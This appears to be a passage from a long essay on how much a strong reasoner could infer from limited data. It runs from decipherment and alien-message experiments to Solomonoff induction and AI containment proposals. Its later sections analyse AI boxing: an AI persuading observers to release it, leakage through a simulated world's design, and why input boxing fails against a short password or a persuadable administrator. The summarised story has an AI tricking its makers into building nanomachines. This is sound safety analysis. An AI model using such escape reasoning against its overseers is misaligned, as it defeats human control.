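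The Indus script, from what is now Pakistan and northwest India, is harder still. Its inscriptions are typically about five signs long, nobody has found a translation, and scholars disagree about whether the language was related to Tamil or to Sanskrit. Some doubt that the signs record a language at all. In November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he and a collaborator had used Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), Claude judged what each sign depicted, such as a fish, translated it into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and checked which language's proper names fitted the seals best. Tamil names fitted best, and they fitted the real seals better than scrambled ones.

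The information architect Harsha Garlapati then ran Japanese through the same code and got a "reading" of a seal too. Scrambling the signs tests whether their order matters, but it doesn't test whether an unrelated language would fit just as well. False matches are easy to find when a seal has five signs and there is some freedom in interpreting each picture.

Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, survives on about two dozen wooden objects with roughly 15,000 signs. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raids and disease killed nearly everyone who might have been able to read it. There is a fair amount of text, and its language is probably an older form of Rapa Nui, which islanders still speak. But scholars generally agree on the subject of only one passage, a calendar of the nights of a lunar month, which they recognised from its crescent signs and its length. One possible reason is that the signs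 were only prompts for reciters. If so, most of the words existed only in the reciters' memories and cannot be recovered from the objects.

### Decipherment by computer

In 2010 Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight presented a program that matched words of Ugaritic, an ancient language of Syria, with related words in Hebrew. *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) improved on it and was the first paper to try such a program on Linear B. The newer program starts with a list of words in the lost language and a list in a known related language, with no translations between them. A neural network uses the program's current guesses about which words match to learn how to convert the spelling of one language into that of the other. An optimisation step then chooses the set of matches that fits best overall, and the network learns again from those.

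| Test | Related words matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Ugaritic with Hebrew, 2010 program | 60.4% |
| Ugaritic with Hebrew, 2019 program | 65.9% |
| Linear B with Greek names, where half the Linear B words have no match | 67.3% |
| Linear B with Greek, where every word has a match | 84.7% |

The researchers used the Greek names to imitate Ventris's use of place names. But they also told the program that the related language was Greek, which Ventris had to discover, and they built in rules from historical linguistics. One rule is that related words usually keep their sounds in the same order. When they removed this rule, accuracy on Ugaritic fell to zero.

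Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020), in *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, studied texts without clear gaps between words and without a known related language. Their program uses knowledge of how people pronounce sounds, such as the fact that a "k" rarely turns into an "m" as a language changes, because the mouth forms them so differently. The program also measures how close two languages are, and it correctly identified relatives of Gothic and Ugaritic. In a test on personal names in Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain, it scored 75.0% when the researchers considered its ten best guesses. It found no strong evidence that Iberian is related to Basque, which agrees with the view most scholars favour. A reasoner without a human mouth, or data about one, would lack the knowledge of pronunciation that made these results possible.

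AI has been far more successful with ciphers in known languages. In 2026 the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It took six hours, and Church needed to know very little about codes or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, says that AI has cracked most of them since mid-September. Tomokiyo expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to work with. According to LaLIST's *Des centaines de textes historiques « déchiffrés » par l’IA* (2026), people now produce plausible solutions faster than anyone can seriously verify them.

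Strong expectations can also mislead a model when it has little text. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers enciphered text in several languages and asked a language model to identify the original language. The model consistently answered English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French.

### Messages designed for strangers

The Knossos scribes were not writing for readers 3,000 years later, but some people have tried to write for readers with whom they share no language, history or biology. In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for radio messages to other worlds. He began with groups of pulses that stand for numbers and introduced signs such as "greater than" by example. He then explained time by comparing numbers with the lengths of signals, before moving on to behaviour.

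In one exchange, a character asks which number gives 10 when multiplied by 4. Another answers 10/4, which the first calls bad. Later the second offers 5/2, which the first calls good. The fractions are equal, so "good" cannot simply mean "true". A careful reader could infer that the senders prefer simple answers and judge one another's work.

The astronomer Frank Drake tried a simpler approach, a picture made of 551 ones and zeros. Since 551 is the product of the primes 19 and 29, the digits can be arranged in only one rectangle other than a single line. Heller (2017) recounts in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* that Drake sent the message in 1962 to nine scientists who had attended a conference on alien life with him. Only Bernard Oliver replied, with a string of digits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. Oliver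 had worked out that Drake's message was a picture, but Heller thinks that even an educated person could hardly have interpreted it. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers decrypted it.

The message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974 used the same trick, with 1,679 digits, the product of the primes 23 and 73. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a method from Hector Zenil and colleagues that can find such a format without relying on prime numbers. It tries many ways of arranging the digits in rows, columns or more dimensions. For each arrangement, it checks how many very short computer programs would produce each small patch and how far an image compressor can shrink the whole. Real pictures have more order than scrambled ones, so the right arrangement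 stands out. The method found the Arecibo message's width of 23 even after the researchers flipped a quarter of the digits. It cannot determine whether a shape in the picture represents a body, a spacecraft or nothing at all.

The astronomer René Heller ran a much larger test in 2016. He posted 1,902,341 digits on social media and asked people to imagine them as a message from a star 50 light years away, received at a stated radio frequency. The digits form seven pages of 359 by 757 dots. The first page shows the page size, the second lists numbers in counting order, the third lists prime numbers and the other four are pictures. Two large numbers above each picture give a length and a time in units based on constants of physics.

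A reader could find the alien's height without identifying the unit of length. The length written above a drawing of a wave is 1.6368 × 10³⁴ units, and the frequency implies a wavelength of 66.3 cm. The length above the alien's picture is 6.048 × 10³⁴ units, or 3.695 times as long, so if the first number is the wavelength, the alien is 2.45 m tall. The time above the wave corresponds to the message's 50-year journey, so the same method gives 180 years for the time above the alien.

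Heller received 66 correct solutions in just over five weeks. About half came from people who worked independently, and the rest drew on online discussions and spoilers. He had also given hints and asked six questions, including how tall the aliens were and how long they typically lived. Without the question about lifespan, solvers could have read 180 years as the age of one individual or the time since somebody drew the picture. Heller accepts that the questions may have steered people, and that a real message might not have a single correct interpretation.

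In May 2023, a European spacecraft near Mars transmitted a message that the artist Daniela de Paulis and her collaborators had designed for a project called *A Sign in Space*. Thousands of people joined an online effort to decode it, and they extracted the data from the radio signal in about ten days. It took another year for Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States, to discover that a simple rule moves the dots in the data to form diagrams of five amino acids. What the senders meant by the amino acids is still open to interpretation.

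### Files written by short programs

A 2022 contest based on "That Alien Message", a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, tested inference from data that contained no pictures and was not designed to teach. The organiser posted a binary file on an online forum and gave members two weeks to work out exactly how it was made, which they did in two days.

Participants first noticed that the data repeated in blocks of eight bytes. They read each block as a number in the standard computer format for decimals and got 2,095 sensible values, beginning 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05. Some numbers were half of an earlier one, and others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. From these clues, one participant worked out the rule. The program takes the next two unused numbers, x and y, and adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end of the list. If either x or y has an absolute value greater than 2, it instead adds half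 of x and moves forward by one number. The participant's short program reproduced the file exactly.

The organiser counted the result as some evidence that intelligence can make sense of strange but structured data. He also regretted using a number format that any programmer could recognise, and admitted that the puzzle was easy because the file contained every number the program had produced. A realistic observer would see only some measurements of a much larger system. He added that a short program can make the task nearly impossible if it outputs cryptographic noise.

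He soon posted a harder puzzle, *Challenge*. Its program was about as long and complex as the first puzzle's, but it used whole numbers and took nearly ten minutes to run. He said he would be shocked if anyone solved it, and by May 2024 nobody had posted a solution in the comments. The lack of a solution is weak evidence that the puzzle was too hard for people, since many may have used up their interest on the first one, as one commenter suggested. It does at least show that a short description doesn't guarantee an easy search. The comments also include advice for future designers, such as putting a recognisable regularity in every layer of a message so that solvers can tell when they are making progress.

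### Conditions for success

Four conditions seem to matter most: the amount of text, a known related language or script, conventions that writer and reader share, and a writer who wants strangers to understand.

| Case | Amount of text | What readers could compare it with | Written for strangers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear B | Over 50,000 signs | Greek, Cretan place names | No | Mostly read |
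| Linear A | About 7,400 signs | Sounds of Linear B, arithmetic | No | A few meanings |
| Indus | About five signs per text | Nothing certain | Unknown | Unread |
| Rongorongo | About 15,000 signs | Probably Rapa Nui | No | One calendar recognised |
| Letter of 1809 | Two dozen lines | A known European language | No, written to be secret | Solved in six hours |
| Drake's test | 551 digits | Pictures, science | Yes | One reply from nine people |
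| Heller's test | 1.9 million digits | Pictures, science, six questions | Yes | 66 correct solutions |
| 2022 contest | 2,095 numbers | A standard number format | No, written as a puzzle | Solved in two days |

Whether a text has a known related language appears to matter more for decipherment than whether its writer wanted to be understood. AI solved a letter that Napoleon's staff had tried to keep strangers from reading, using an evening's worth of computing. Eight of the nine scientists who received Drake's message sent no answer, although he had meant it to be understood. Rongorongo suggests that a known related language isn't enough if the writing omits most of the language it records.

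Technical data are far more plentiful than any ancient script, and the people who produced them wanted colleagues to understand them. But colleagues already know what a salary or a birthday is, so the producers seldom explain either. A domain-restricted AI with only the figures from a payroll could easily find the totals, as scholars did in Linear A, but would have much more trouble working out that the figures were wages.

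## The argument that a superintelligence could infer the world from a few observations

Decipherers needed outside knowledge to read Linear B, and most of the scientists who received Drake's 551 digits could not work out what they meant. A strong reasoner might do far better with the same evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), which inspired the 2022 puzzle contest, makes the best-known argument that it would.

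### The story

The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one each second. Read as ones and zeros, the changes form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. All 4,194,304 bits take about seven weeks to arrive.

Over the next ten years, scientists narrow the explanations to two. The grid is either a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change by fixed rules. To guard against theories that only fit in hindsight, they show new students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives, it fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid shows how the movements accelerate, and by the fifth, new grids look almost exactly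 as people expect.

The people in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens who send the grids stand for its human makers. The ten years between grids represent how much thinking a fast AI could do between two frames of a video. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, as a hypothesis though perhaps not the leading one. It might even guess the theory from one frame, if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

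After physics, the people in the story work out the aliens' psychology, persuade the aliens to provide internet access and trick one of them into mixing the chemicals for tiny machines, all within three of the aliens' days. They learn the psychology from millennia of further frames rather than from the first few grids. In those frames, the aliens make signs with their tentacles to teach the word "rock". The people also draw on theories about how such creatures could have evolved.

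### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability that a reasoner still gives to possible worlds. An ideal reasoner could therefore narrow the possibilities by a factor of up to 2ⁿ with n bits.
2. The laws of physics are fairly simple, so an ideal reasoner gives them a relatively high probability before it sees any data.
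3. Human science is nowhere near this limit, so a superintelligence could get much more from the same data.

If a theory takes k bits to write down, a reasoner who favours simple theories might give it a starting probability of 2^(−k), and would then need about k bits of evidence to consider it likely. One of Yudkowsky's defenders guesses that general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. A single grid in the story contains about 500 times as many bits.

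Yudkowsky accepts that a repetitive message holds no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity unrelated to it. Most of the dispute depends on the second point. A theory needs k bits that favour it over its rivals, and a picture can contain millions of bits that the theory and its rivals all predict equally well.

### Solomonoff induction

The ideal reasoner in this argument uses Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the early 1960s. It treats every possible explanation of some data as a computer program that prints them. Let x be the data so far, written as a string of bits. Each program p gets a weight of 2^(−length(p)), with its length in bits, and the weight of the data is

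M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

No complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total at or below 1. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the data are "01" repeated 500 times. A program that prints "01" forever might take 50 bits, and one that lists these thousand digits and then prints only 1s might take 1,050. The shorter program has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives a probability of almost 1 that the next digit is 0.

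The method also learns quickly. If a program of k bits produces the data, M(x) can never fall below 2^(−k). Whenever the method gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, M(x) falls by at least half, so this can happen at most k times, however long the data continue. If the world's program is 8,000 bits long, an ideal reasoner would make at most 8,000 wrong guesses.

However, the program has to print the pixels as well as contain the laws of physics, so it must also specify where in the universe the camera is, what is in front of it and how the file stores colours. These details could take far more bits than the laws. With only a few frames, an ideal reasoner might well prefer a program with stranger laws and a shorter description of the camera.

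No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. To calculate M(x), it would have to identify every program that eventually prints x. Some programs run for ever without printing x, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general method can identify them all. A computer could keep running more programs for longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x. Its estimate would rise towards the true value, but it could never determine how close the estimate was.

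Setting a time limit for each program makes the calculation possible in principle but not in practice, since there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ strings of 8,000 bits to try. Switching programming languages also changes each program's length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This difference matters little when there is a lot of data, but with three frames it could determine which theory ranks first.

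The third premise is still true, since human science is far from the limit. But every possible machine is also far from the limit, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much of it a superintelligence could close. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never get near the limit. A real superintelligence would have to use shortcuts to search for theories, as scientists do, and the unsolved forum puzzle suggests that a short program can be very hard to find.

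### Objections from a physicist

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal assumes that the AI can decode the image file and accepts that it would learn an enormous amount from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, for example, the points near its centre move further than those near its edges, and some markings vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side. The AI could work out from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. With a third frame, it could measure acceleration.

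titotal's first objection is that further frames soon add very little. Once the AI knows that the apple falls with constant acceleration, frame 2,001 tells it almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not. Likewise, a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than a small one. Three frames are in fact barely enough to start with, because they give only one measurement of the apple's acceleration. The AI would need a fourth to check whether the acceleration is constant.

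A constant acceleration also fits many theories. The ground might pull on everything equally, objects might have some unseen charge, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other. That is, if anything, evidence against the theory. To keep it, the AI would have to assume that an object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple is out of view. Even then, it couldn't tell whether the force weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube or not at all.

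The measurements that would settle the matter are far too fine for a webcam. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, and makes a mistake in the calculation. The force between them is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post gives 2 × 10⁻¹², apparently because it leaves out this division. Alone in empty space, the apples would therefore meet in a little over a day, not the five days given in the post. Even with this correction, the webcam couldn't detect the attraction, as the following figures for a fall of one metre show.

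| Quantity | Size in nanometres |
|---|---|
| One pixel, if 1,000 pixels cover the metre | 1,000,000 |
| Extra distance because gravity strengthens as the apple nears the Earth | about 50 |
| Difference between general relativity and Newton's theory | on the order of 1 |
| Movement towards a second apple half a metre away | about 0.003 |

Software can locate an edge to a fraction of a pixel, but not to a twenty-thousandth of one. Wind is also a problem because a gentle breeze pushes one apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls it. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg and a delicate balance shielded from draughts to measure this kind of attraction in 1798.

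The early evidence for general relativity was just as hard to get. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. titotal puts the discrepancy at 38 arcseconds a century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate, but the modern figure is about 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so detecting the discrepancy required telescopes and very long records. Measuring how much the sun bends starlight, at most 1.75 arcseconds, required photographs taken during an eclipse.

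Grass is no better as evidence, because its shape depends on its unknown weight, stiffness and internal biology. The post shows a picture of an apple and another of grass, and reveals at the end that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently derived general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

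### What the defenders reply

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that considering a theory is different from believing it. titotal takes the claim to mean that the AI would give general relativity a decently high probability, but Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would be considering it as a hypothesis. A superintelligence could keep a huge number of theories in mind, and one that had explored the mathematics of curved spaces would certainly have come across the equations of general relativity.

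How seriously a superintelligence took each theory would depend on how simple the theory is. General relativity and Newton's theory predict the same pixels in an ordinary video, so watching one doesn't change the odds between them. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down, it starts a million times less likely than Newton's theory and stays that way after any number of frames. If it takes 100 more bits, the factor is about 10³⁰, and calling it "under consideration" means very little.

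Some defenders think that Newton's theory and general relativity are about equally simple. They suggest that Newton's looks simpler to us because we take flat space for granted and don't count the symbols needed to define it. titotal finds this hard to believe for an AI with three frames. Einstein had strong reasons to think that nothing travels faster than light, which made general relativity a natural next step, but those reasons came from experiments with electricity and light. One defender agreed that this evidence makes the theory much more natural, and declined to defend the three-frame claim.

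Others expect a real photograph to contain much more than the apple's motion. One set out how a patient reader who had never seen our world might interpret a single raw frame:

1. The file has 1,572,864 bytes. The values nearly repeat every three bytes, and again every 1,024 groups of three, so the file is probably a grid of 1,024 by 512 cells with three numbers in each.
2. The three numbers in a cell tend to rise and fall together, so they probably measure similar things.
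3. A short program can trace rays through a three-dimensional scene of simple shapes, using geometry but no physics. With enough adjustment, such a scene matches the grid better than any flat pattern that is equally simple to describe.
4. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes around objects. The fringes suggest that the three numbers are the strengths of light at three frequencies.
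5. The balance between the three may match the spectrum of a hot body such as the sun. Physicists first needed quantum theory to explain that spectrum, so the reader might arrive at the theory too.

Finding the grid and a three-dimensional scene seems plausible, given how quickly forum members solved the first puzzle file. Inferring quantum theory from them is much more doubtful. Three colour filters give only three points, which many curves pass through, and the reader doesn't know what temperature is. Most video is also heavily compressed, and the defender admitted that decoding it could be harder than all the other steps combined. A critic gave the example of a megabyte of machine readings. A reader could find enough structure to compress the file well and still not know whether a given number was a temperature or a distance.

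The frame might actually reveal more about its viewers than about gravity, because its three colour channels are a trace of human colour vision.

titotal concludes that even the greatest intelligence needs observations suited to the question. The arithmetic supports this for general relativity and a webcam. It doesn't refute the broader idea that a strong reasoner could get far more than people do from data that distinguish between theories, and titotal expects any real AI to have much more to work with than two pictures.

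### A model trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits well has also learned the underlying law. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict each next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

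To test whether the model had learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on simulated systems, they used software to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. When they applied the same software to predictions from a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

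Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models a planet's positions and ten examples of the force, without naming the quantity. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although their training data surely covered Newton's law. The test was small, and much stronger models have since replaced these three.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first model failed. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training it had no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, its internal map of space was too distorted to give reliable distances. The researchers gave a new model ordinary numbers instead, and added random errors to its training data so that small mistakes would not build up.

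The new model predicted orbits well but still didn't use forces. When it could see the last 100 positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, much as Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton. Liu and colleagues then let it see only the last two. In Newton's theory, two positions are enough, because over a short time Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

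With too little data to fit an ellipse, the model had to compute the acceleration. The researchers could then read the force from its internal activity with a score of 0.999 out of 1, up from about 0.9.

Restricting the model to two positions was a hint about physics from people who already knew the answer. They also had to know about forces to look for them inside the model. Without the hint, nothing favored Newton's law, because the model's ellipses gave more accurate long-range predictions. The result shows that a model can predict accurately without discovering the simplest explanation, even after billions of data points, but it doesn't limit what a strong reasoner could do.

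### Models trained on old texts

A more direct test of scientific discovery would give an AI only what people knew before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that developers would train a model on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Cheng (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version in which the model's knowledge stops at 1901 and the goal is to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity.

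Several people have built models of this kind. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and learned from about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* Hla gave it descriptions of observations that had puzzled physicists, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But Zhang Jiaxin reports that it mostly failed and tended to imitate the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, learned from about 40 billion tokens of pre-1905 books and newspapers.

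Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford led work on a larger model, Talkie-1930. According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*, it has 13 billion parameters and learned only from English texts published before 1931. Yet it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Zhang Jiaxin explains that old documents don't always have accurate dates and that digitisation introduces errors and later material. Designers of domain-restricted AI worry about this kind of leakage, which would make a successful rediscovery hard to trust.

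As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a model that passes the 1911 test. The failures are weak evidence about stronger systems, because the models that failed are tiny by current standards and much less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training.

Passing the test would not prove the claim about the apple either, because the model would start with knowledge that three frames of an apple could not supply. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have learned Newton's theory, special relativity, the equations of electricity and magnetism, and the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. By the end of that year, Einstein had also published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and a first prediction that the sun bends starlight.

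In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind uses the same history to argue that language models lack an ability that Einstein had. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds general patterns in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Einstein had no premises from which to deduce his new theory, and he had too little data for induction because Mercury's orbit was the only known conflict with Newton's theory. Zahavy thinks that language models are structurally incapable of the abduction this required and would need models of the physical world to do it. Einstein's success still partly supports Yudkowsky, because it shows that a few well-chosen facts can be enough for someone who already knows a great deal of physics.

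AI has since become very good at deduction. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. Some of this work involves new ideas. In May, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist and computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment, called the result a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the literature.

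But a proof needs no observations, because it depends only on axioms. A system that can prove such theorems could presumably develop all the mathematics of general relativity without observing anything, and calculate what each rival theory predicts much faster than any physicist. To find out which theory describes this world, it would still need a measurement for which the theories predict different results. Similarly, to learn contingent facts about people, it would need data that contain traces of those facts.

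## Which facts about people could be inferred and which could not

A strong reasoner would need traces of people in the data to learn facts about them that could have been otherwise. Other facts about people might follow from general principles, and no filter on the data would stop the reasoner from working those out.

### What a simulated world reveals about its designers

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, discusses building advanced AI inside a simulated world, where people could study it before it could affect the real world. Observers would receive some information from the simulation, so an AI that understood human psychology could behave in ways that persuade them to let it out. Chalmers expects that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily work out much of that psychology. He concludes that designers must also stop information from leaking in, which means not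 talking to the AI or giving it data about people.

People who design a simulated world for an AI cannot keep all information about themselves out of it. Chalmers accepts that the AI will be able to infer some things from the world's design, and he advises designers to avoid quirks and anything else that hints at a designer. In a footnote, he imagines an "unintelligent design" movement inside the simulation, which would search the world for flaws that reveal its creators' weaknesses.

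Chalmers considers a shortcut in which designers save computing power by simulating the physical world with one program and running the AIs' minds with another. An AI that examined its own body would presumably find no brain. Chalmers thinks such AIs would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate things. A more suspicious AI might infer that its designers had taken a shortcut.

Chalmers argues that removing every quirk from a simulated world would still not be enough, since a superintelligence might plan an escape just because it could have designers. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a plan that has to work on every conceivable kind of designer is much harder to make than one aimed at people who are curious, busy and eager for cures for diseases. Chalmers thinks a simulated world can't be perfectly sealed, but he still recommends using one for early systems, which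 would be less able to exploit any information that leaked in.

Nick Bostrom gives a similar warning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Superintelligence 13*, a summary for an online reading group. He uses "stunting" to mean deliberately weakening an AI, and limiting its information is one way to do this. He cautions that a strong AI may infer much even when its access to information looks limited, and that an AI weak enough to be safe may not be useful.

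A member of the reading group proposed an AI that is never shown any program code. The member thought it could still invent a programming language. But if it escaped, it would know nothing about the computer systems people use, and would need several weeks to learn how to break into them.

### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposes separating an AI's ability to learn from what it already knows. The difference between inventing a programming language and knowing an existing one is central to this proposal. An advanced AI would build the smallest system that can still learn well ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). Vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so the smallest learner would leave it out.

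Such a learner could not work out the vocabulary by thinking alone. Drexler asks whether a dictionary it guessed would be Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language). Even if general knowledge of how languages work narrowed each of 10,000 words to a thousand possible forms, identifying the right form would take about 10 bits per word. The learner would therefore still need about 100,000 bits from data that depend on the language.

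Drexler extends the argument to most academic fields. Much of biology depends on history, and chemistry depends on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. Only mathematics, logic, computer science and similar subjects would have to remain in the smallest learner. Specific plans for the outside world would also tend to disappear, because they require facts about it.

The argument applies only to sources that are independent of the missing facts, and technical data seldom are. Nobody can derive English from the prime numbers, but a program with a function called `send_invoice` contains some English. Drexler concedes that how much a system can infer may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when it has samples of informal knowledge about the world.

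His main remedy is knowledge metering, in which developers control and audit what each system learns. They could train one system on theorems and another on the design of hypersonic aircraft, and give neither any data on politics or geography. Since the tasks may also contain information about the world, he would have each system start every task from the same saved state, so that it retains nothing from the previous one.

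Restarting works better when each task is small. In the day-of-rest example, a system that restarted after every code change would never learn more than 0.106 bits on average, but one that received a hundred changes in a single task would learn the day almost for certain.

Drexler also sketches an engineering system in which one program talks with users and another turns their wishes into a purely physical specification, which is all that the design programs see. This would hide the users' language and small talk, but a specification for a platform 45 cm high that supports 150 kg still describes a seat. The system would also keep a catalogue of good designs, which partly undoes the effect of the restarts. Drexler would store each design in a short standard form to remove incidental detail, but a catalogue of 500 chairs would still show how high people like to sit.

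### Input boxing

Input boxing is an attempt to guarantee that an AI can't reliably escape, however intelligent it is, by limiting the information it receives. If escaping requires at least a certain number of bits about its surroundings, an AI with fewer can't reliably do it. The idea's supporters assume that the AI extracts everything it can from its training data and sensors, so they would limit both. They admit that this is hard in practice, since even a crude camera might pick up vibrations from people talking nearby.

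The proposal relies on a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They studied how far a controller can reduce the disorder of a system, which they measure as entropy. A blind controller acts without looking, like a heater on a timer. A sighted one measures first, like a thermostat. If X is the system's initial state and C is the controller's state, then

reduction with sight ≤ greatest blind reduction + I(X;C)

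Each bit that the controller observes can therefore remove at most one bit of disorder beyond what blind control could achieve.

For example, a switch might be equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping the switch without observing it leaves it equally likely to be on or off. A controller that observes the switch's state can make sure it ends up off, which removes one bit of disorder using one bit of observation.

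Touchette and Lloyd point out that the controller would need no information if it could force the switch off from either position. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the theorem for safety, because an AI that can erase a disk doesn't need to know what is on it.

*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) links success and information in a different way. It considers an environment with n states and m possible actions, where every set of rules for how actions change the state is equally likely in advance. A fixed policy that is optimal for some goal conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. With 1,000 states and 8 actions, that is 3,000 bits. The result supports the idea that acting well requires knowledge, but it applies to a policy that picks the best action in every state, while an AI trying to escape would need only one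 working route.

### The password objection

The main objection to input boxing is that a few bits of information can give someone a lot of control. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a control panel with a million switches in random positions. An intruder who guesses the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of being right, and so controls about a billionth of a switch on average. Knowing the password would give the intruder control of all million switches, so 50 bits of knowledge would provide a million bits of control.

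This example is consistent with the theorem. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the baseline as the most that blind control could achieve from any starting distribution. In one such distribution the password never changes, so a blind controller with that password built in would open the panel every time. The baseline is therefore already a million bits, and the theorem allows a sighted controller up to 1,000,050 bits, so it offers no protection against an AI that has learned a 50-bit password.

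Supporters of input boxing reply that a password is useful only if it leads to further information, which a boxed AI could not collect. They argue that, at any moment, a piece of information is worth no more than itself combined with what the AI already knows. This reply works for a password that opens a library, but not for one that opens the control panel, where a single action is enough.

Another reply is that the intruder must also know what the panel does. A full list of the rules for a million switches would take more bits than the intruder gains in control, but rules are usually regular enough to describe briefly, as in "this password turns everything off." It also matters that someone built the panel. Few natural systems let a short code control so much, but human institutions depend on systems that do, such as signatures, bank details and orders from a superior. An administrator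 who could be persuaded by a few well-chosen sentences is much the same kind of system.

The number of bits an AI has is a poor measure of the danger, which depends more on what the bits are about. Supporters of input boxing have considered limiting only hazardous information, which they expect to be more practical, but this would give up the guarantee that made the proposal attractive.

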